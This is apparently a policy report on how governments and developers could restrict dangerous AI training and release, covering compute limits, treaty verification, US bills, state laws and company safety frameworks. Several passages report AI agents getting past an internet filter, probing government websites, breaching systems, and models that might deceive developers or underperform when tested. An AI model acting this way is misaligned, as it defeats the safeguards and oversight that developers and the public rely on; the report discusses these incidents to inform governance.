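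Courts have also separated what code expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order that barred a website from posting it, because the law behind the order was aimed at the program's function. Under this approach, the government has to show that a restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't limit much more speech than necessary. A rule that required developers to withhold only the weights of the most dangerous models, and let them publish their research papers, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a rule covering every large model would be much harder to defend.

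Even a true prior restraint can be lawful if the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others published similar information.

A government trying to block a model's release could lose its case in the same way. Its evidence of harm would be strongest for the first model able to help a small group cause a pandemic. If another company had already published an equally capable model, the government would struggle to show that one more release would do any harm. It would therefore have to go to court within the few months before competitors catch up.

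The procedure for blocking a release matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The American AI Security Act meets the first requirement, because a developer can release its model if the government misses the deadline. Anthropic's proposal goes further towards meeting the other two by giving the decision to a judge. The unpublished framework would do badly on this test if it became compulsory, because a developer can't show that it has met a standard it isn't allowed to see.

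## Can governments stop a dangerous model from being developed?

If a government blocks only the release of a model, the developer still has it, and staff could misuse it or thieves could steal it. Preventing the training avoids both risks because the model never exists. A limit on training probably also raises fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publishing weights, because it restricts the use of computers rather than publication. No major government has set such a limit, though members of Congress proposed one in September 2026.

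### Why governments can control training

Software is hard to control because it is easy to copy, but training a large model takes a great deal of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this helps governments. Large data centres are hard to hide because they hold thousands of chips and draw a lot of power. Governments can withhold chips from someone, which they can't do with ideas that have already spread. Officials can count chips and work out how much training they allow. The chips also come from very few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

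The largest sites have become even easier to see. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres puts Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Smaller training runs are much harder to notice. The table below is based on NVIDIA's H100, an older chip that can do up to 989 trillion operations a second, with an assumed training speed of half that.

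| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 26 | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | 4 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | 40 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | 400 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips for the bottom row would cost roughly $800 million, which few organisations could spend unnoticed. The chips for the top row would cost less than $100,000, so a small company could buy them. Governments can therefore police the largest runs far more easily than the small ones, and lower limits are harder to enforce.

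### Enforcing a limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Their paper includes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt the training most likely to produce it, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers best guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

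*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check whether others were obeying such rules, but leaves open what the rules should be. Together, the two papers show what a government would have to do.

The draft treaty would start by giving each country 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. The country would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. To find undeclared chips, governments would use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips would leave too many old ones unmonitored, even if the old ones became a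 small share of the total.

American export controls show how difficult this would be. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, and that the Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. A week earlier, the department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A register would therefore have to record who uses the chips as well as where they are.

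The US government has also approved chip sales to China that would make a training limit harder to enforce. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If the approved chips were each as fast as an H100 and all worked together at half speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

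A US bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders in March 2026 would halt the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The Energy Department would also keep something like a register, publishing detailed quarterly reports on each AI data centre, and could inspect the sites and demand records, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still train new models on the chips they already had.

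Once governments know where the chips are, they have to decide how much training to allow.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance notice and approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban's computation threshold would be a tenth of the one for the EU's strictest rules and a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods. They point out that countries have accepted limits below their existing strength before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers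 to scrap dozens of warships.

Inspectors would enforce these limits at the data centres. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show them all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could request saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Companies would have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but the copies held by the technical body would give thieves another target.

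Governments would also have to verify what the chips had been doing. Suppose a rule allows runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company with 10,000 H100s reports one run of that size over 90 days. At half their peak speed, its chips could have done about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The company says it used the rest to answer customers' questions. If inspectors can't confirm this, the company could have used that computation for a secret run nearly three times the legal size.

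Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a record of what they have run | Unsolved security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Inspectors compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
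| Sensors and partial repeats | Inspectors measure power use and repeat parts of the declared work to see if the results match | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowing | Staff report violations | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence work | Each state spies on the others | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

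They think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But a determined state could probably evade the first three until researchers make much more progress on the technical problems. The other three could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. In the meantime, the draft treaty would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips.

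Finally, a government has to punish breaches. The treaty's members would begin with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt a project by other means. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. The United States and China, the two leading members, would be the hardest to punish. Both would have to agree before the treaty's council could act, and the council approves inspections at short notice, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. The other could treat the refusal as evidence of cheating, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but it would have to act largely alone.

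### The superintelligence ban bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's permission to build or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

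The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train such a system, modify it, fine-tune it (adapt the finished model with a short period of extra training), or deploy it if it was still unreleased, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place, so a president or Congress could prolong it by withholding appointments or money.

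Without a ban on modification, a developer could keep improving the models it already had. But unless the department allowed exceptions, the ban would also prevent a developer from retraining a released model to fix a weakness. Stopping training would not by itself stop a company's staff from using a dangerous model that already existed.

The threshold would miss some strong models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which probably falls just below it. The bill partly makes up for this by also restricting certain abilities in models of any size. Casar says it would halt work on AI that can develop biochemical weapons or build new AI in place of people, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

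The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might have decided that some existing models qualified. The later wording covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The definition matters because the department would supervise the destruction of any system that met it.

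The penalties are much harsher than the fines in other AI bills. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A rich company may decide it can afford a fine, but its executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Recklessness may be hard to prove, though, if a model acquires a banned ability that its developer did not expect.

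Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The House and Senate versions both went to committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to put a pause at the top of their agenda on "day 1", but they would have to reintroduce the bill in January and then overcome a likely veto.

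A milder bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal programme to test advanced models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes the bill as a welcome first step but criticises it for not requiring developers to tell the government about a model before training it or using it internally. Officials might therefore not learn of the model's abilities until the public did.

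### What state laws require before release

No American law stops a training run, but California's SB 53 applies to models before release. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house.

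The law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. This gives officials some warning about models that a company never plans to sell. But the company assesses the risks itself, and the state can't order it to stop work on a model.

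SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of a critical safety incident covers escapes and thefts that cause death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar incident only if the model had deceived it in this way. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue.

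New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's law, including its coverage of internal use. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, so its officials should hear of one sooner than California's. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training a model.

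### Ways around a limit

Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit by reducing the computation needed for a given ability. LawAI, which studies AI law, warns that thresholds based on training computation can become obsolete for this reason. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, keeping the same protection would require lowering the draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three.

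A government could respond by lowering the limit. The superintelligence bill provides for annual changes. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could make an urgent change at once, which would last 30 days unless the council approved it. But Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't keep lowering the limit forever, because home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They think it would be wrong to monitor home computers and doubt that anyone could.

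They would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to interview and watch. This is the least convincing part of the plan. One good idea can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would take nearly two years at the usual rate. A research ban would also raise the free-speech problem that a limit on chips mostly avoids. The United States restricts some nuclear research, but a better training method, unlike a nuclear secret, would help anyone who had a few chips. Without an effective research ban, a limit on computation only delays a capability.

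Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. The draft treaty limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, including for models whose weights are already public. The limit does not cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts or letting a model do more computation before it answers. Scher and colleagues recognise this gap and cite OpenAI's o-series models, which do more computation before answering. Inspectors could restrict this extra computation in the large data centres they monitor, but not on a few chips in an office, where the superintelligence bill's ban on fine-tuning would be just as hard to enforce.

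A developer might try to hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites. Forty sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, on chips costing about $20 million, if linking the sites didn't slow them down. The draft treaty would forbid this, because it treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but a chip seller could mistake the project for 40 unrelated customers.

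In practice, the links between sites would slow the work, and each extra site and employee would raise the risk of discovery. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 400 such sites and about $200 million. Hidden projects are therefore a serious problem for a low limit, but less so for a high one. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for months, and don't claim that they would catch small ones. A government with its own secret data centre would be harder to catch than a company. Scher and colleagues think large secret sites probably didn't exist in 2025 but may appear as governments realise how valuable AI is, which is one of their reasons for acting soon.

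The most common argument against a limit is that rival states would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't bind anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries could together use their great influence over trade and the supply of chips to persuade or force others to join. Much would still depend on Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

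Rivals have limited their most dangerous weapons before. Sanders compared the task to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Baker and colleagues say a serious scare can quickly make such cooperation possible, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. A treaty on AI that held in most countries for several years would still be worth having if the danger is a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals. But if one superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI fears, a single country building one would defeat the treaty.

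The hardest problem is that nobody can detect a dangerous ability until the model exists. A law against models that are good at exploiting software flaws would have applied to GLM-5.3 only after Z.AI had the weights, because the company had not intended it to gain that skill. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit computation instead because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. This is a crude substitute, since it blocks large models that would have been harmless and allows small ones that turn out to be dangerous. The draft treaty tries to block fewer harmless models by exempting applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

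Testing during training would reduce the second error. Inspectors could examine saved copies of the model and stop the run when a dangerous ability began to appear. The developer would still have to guard or destroy the partly trained model, but it would probably be weaker than the finished one. Such testing is more precise than a limit on computation alone, but it fails if an ability appears suddenly between two tests or if the model performs below its real ability when tested.

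All of these measures give governments powers they could abuse. An agency that can track chips and question researchers could favour some companies or spy on them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

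### The training pauses of 2026

Developers have already paused some training themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

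*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, announced the planned bill on 3 September. According to MeriTalk, the office complained that none of the big AI companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour earlier statements that they would halt or pause if their technology became unsafe. That was too harsh, since two of them had just paused some of their work. But neither had stopped all training, and OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the day the bill was announced.

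OpenAI went further later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

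The pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically possible. A developer can interrupt training, keep the saved weights and continue weeks later, while still earning money from models already on sale. Developers could therefore comply with a government order to pause.

OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence that a government could enforce such an order. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to restart, and it had strong reasons to want its own agents under control. It also had complete access to its computers, yet in July it overlooked a running copy of a model it thought it had shut down. An inspector facing an uncooperative company would know far less. The pauses were also too short to show whether a company would stay stopped while a competitor overtook it.

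The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to coordinate. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to slow the pace and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Neither company made a firm promise about speed. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

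A binding limit would need government action, and the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, have only begun to talk. After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scher and colleagues propose starting with modest steps like these to build confidence before countries accept inspections. But an incident channel doesn't oblige either country to count its chips or limit training, and the day after the announcement Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

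## What capability should trigger restraint, and at which step?

The leading developers have tried to set limits on what a model can do rather than on the computation used to build it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. According to a UK government press release, in the most extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their thresholds.

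The promise covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, and the promise carries no penalty for breaking it. The UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but more than two years later the companies still use their own.

### OpenAI's two levels

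OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. OpenAI wrote it to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's draft bill. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the framework mostly concerns harms that a later recall couldn't undo.

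Each ability has two levels. At the High level, a model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of threat.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without a person |
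| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does AI research without people, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

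What OpenAI has to do depends on the level and on the step the model has reached.

| Ability and level | Training | Internal use | Restricted release | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Secure the weights | Nothing further | Safeguards against misuse | The same | The same, with tests that include retraining |
| Hacking, High | Secure the weights | Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, if the use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse | The same | The same, with tests that include retraining |
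| AI research, High | Secure the weights | Nothing further | No specific safeguard | No specific safeguard | No specific safeguard |
| Any of the three, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards of a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not yet defined | The same | The same | The same |

In OpenAI's framework, hacking is the only ability for which the High level triggers safeguards on internal use. If a model reaches High in AI research, OpenAI must protect its weights, but the framework lists no particular safeguards for how staff and automated systems use the model. A general rule still requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High model. Apollo Research's scenario of a company secretly automating its own research begins with internal use, where the framework provides the least protection.

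OpenAI would also apply the same capability thresholds to open weights as to a hosted service, even though nobody can reverse the release of open weights. It would separately review the decision to publish and test the model after retraining, as it did with gpt-oss.

The High level in biology compares a model with the tools people had in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the problem of small risks that add up, but another clause partly reintroduces it by letting OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor did and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. This last requirement slows a race to the bottom, but a company could still lower its standards while remaining more protective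 than a careless competitor.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the High level for hacking as vague and the Critical level as extremely demanding. A model that makes human hackers much faster without automating their work might fall below both.

### How the other developers differ

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had the simplest rule. If a model would give significant help towards one of the attacks on Meta's list, the company would not release it, and only a core research team could use it until Meta had reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. The list covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI research. The word "uniquely" makes the second limit depend on what other tools can do, so Meta could be free to continue developing a model if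 a competitor released one that enabled the same attack.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one. For models with advanced ability in AI research, it also reviews large-scale internal use. It recommends protecting the weights of these models at roughly RAND's security levels SL3 or SL4, compared with SL2 for hacking and biology. The stronger protection is sensible because a thief could use a model that can do AI research to build other models.

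Anthropic weakened its commitment the most. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities required. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now relies on regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work.

| Developer | What restricts release | What adds protection earlier | What stops training |
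|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | High, until safeguards are adequate | High for security, Critical for other safeguards | Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic (2026) | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons, until safeguards are in place | Its own risk assessments | No fixed level, and no pause without a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Any critical capability level, until it approves a safety case | The same levels for security, and AI research for internal use | No fixed level |
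| Meta (2025) | High | High, by limiting who can use the model | Critical |

Anthropic's reasoning is partly convincing, because if one company pauses and its competitors don't, the same ability arrives a little later from someone who may be less careful. But a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead may almost never apply. OpenAI released a comparable model 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy also has no formal threshold for hacking, the ability that led it to hold back Mythos Preview.

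OpenAI loosened its own rules in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), measured after safeguards. The new version allowed the release of models rated High if they had adequate protection, and it added the clause about competitors. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further study. But it made AI research a separate category, with a level at which development must halt.

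Some of these promises now have a little legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. A company that ignored its own published threshold could break the law in California, though it could rewrite the plan instead. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code.

### A delay that no rule required

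Late in 2026, Anthropic did more than its weakened policy required. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next major model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision.

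Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait longer if its protections aren't good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is restraint at the earliest of the five steps, and it didn't require anyone to find a dangerous ability first. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay. The company alone decides what is good enough, and it can change its mind if a competitor pulls ahead.

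Amodei wants the law to go further than his company's policy. As Mynavi News summarises his proposals, developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. If a model reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards, the authorities could block its training or use. A legal duty would also bind competitors, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own pledge.

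Some critics think even this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how close researchers are to making highly capable AI safe, which no capability threshold can settle.

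### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the first to apply its Critical level to a real model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and discussions with experts.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued other work under closer monitoring. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they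 can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is fairly strong, though the company collected it itself. Working with experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

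The release began two days later, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially offered the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. Ordinary users got a version with stronger safeguards. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The threshold affected both development and release, but its effect is hard to separate from the Hugging Face breach's. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training mainly to the breach. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to apply the strictest security to all work with the model and to monitor it whenever it used software tools. The finding probably also explains the limits on the hacking functions, since the framework requires stronger safeguards before a Critical model goes on sale.

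OpenAI did not stop all development, although the framework uses the word "halt". The company could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards on 7 August and therefore needed to stop only the work that lacked them. That is a fair reading, but it shows how much freedom the text allows. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

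In later decisions, OpenAI distinguished between users as well as between models. It built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit software flaws, and rated it Critical too. On 5 November it released the model to a small group of vetted customers, which gave some defenders an ability that OpenAI would not sell to everyone. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

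OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model's behaviour, as well as its ability, can therefore be a reason for restraint. This matters most for internal use, where a very capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't.

### Days of exposure

None of these frameworks quantifies the difference between a hosted and an open-weight release. A simple, illustrative calculation shows how large it could be.

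Suppose a model is expected to cause harm h on each day that attackers can use it. If the model is available for T days and a government will accept at most B in total harm, the release is acceptable when h × T ≤ B. The government can therefore accept daily harm of at most B / T.

If the developer can withdraw a hosted model after three days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the limit on expected daily harm is B / 3. If it publishes the weights and competitors publish an equivalent model after 120 days, the limit is B / 120, which is 40 times lower. A model's test score might have to fall by a lot or a little to meet the lower limit.

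| Days before recall | Days before an equivalent open model | How much stricter the open-weight limit is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 40 times |
| 3 | 210 | 70 times |
| 30 | 120 | 4 times |
| 120 | 120 | No stricter |

Slow detection removes most of the advantage of hosting, and Anthropic took about three months to discover the first breach by its own models. Good filters increase that advantage. If a hosted service's filters stop 90% of harmful use and an attacker can remove every safeguard from the open version, the ratio rises from 40 to 400.

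The calculation stops at 120 days because attackers could then use the competitor's model instead. It therefore measures marginal risk and leaves out the danger that builds up over a series of releases.

It also assumes that harm accumulates steadily, which is roughly true of ordinary cybercrime, where many attackers break into one organisation after another. The commentary on OpenAI's framework makes the related argument that somebody will probably notice small-scale misuse of a hosted model before large-scale misuse happens, and that the developer can then withdraw the model.

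This reasoning fails for a single sudden catastrophe. Suppose each day brings a one-in-10,000 chance that someone gets the help they need to start a pandemic that kills a million people. Over the hosted release's three days, the chance is 0.03%, or 300 expected deaths. Over the open release's 120 days, it is about 1.2%, or almost 12,000 expected deaths. The open release is still about 40 times worse, but few governments would accept the hosted one either. If a terrorist is already waiting for a capable model, most of the danger may fall on the first day, and the remaining 119 would add little.

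The sum also leaves out theft and breaches before release.

The kind of harm should therefore decide which step a threshold restricts. For hacking that does damage gradually, a government can tolerate a more capable model on a well-monitored service than as published weights. Once a model can attack well-protected systems by itself, restrictions have to begin with internal use, because the model may attack one during a test. If a model's abilities could kill very large numbers of people in one attack, hosted and open releases need the same strict limit. That limit has to apply before training ends if a foreign state might steal the weights and use them for such an attack. For models that can do AI research, the important step to restrict is internal use.

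### Why tests can come too late

A threshold is useful only if the developer knows that a model has reached it. The full tests can be run only on a trained model, as the case of GLM-5.3 showed, so they can guide the decision to release a model but not the decision to build it.

Tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or give the model better tools. A test can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, so the benchmark could no longer show how much better the model might be. OpenAI also worried that some of the software flaws in the benchmark had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. During the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown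 flaws, which shows that measuring a dangerous ability can involve letting the model use it.

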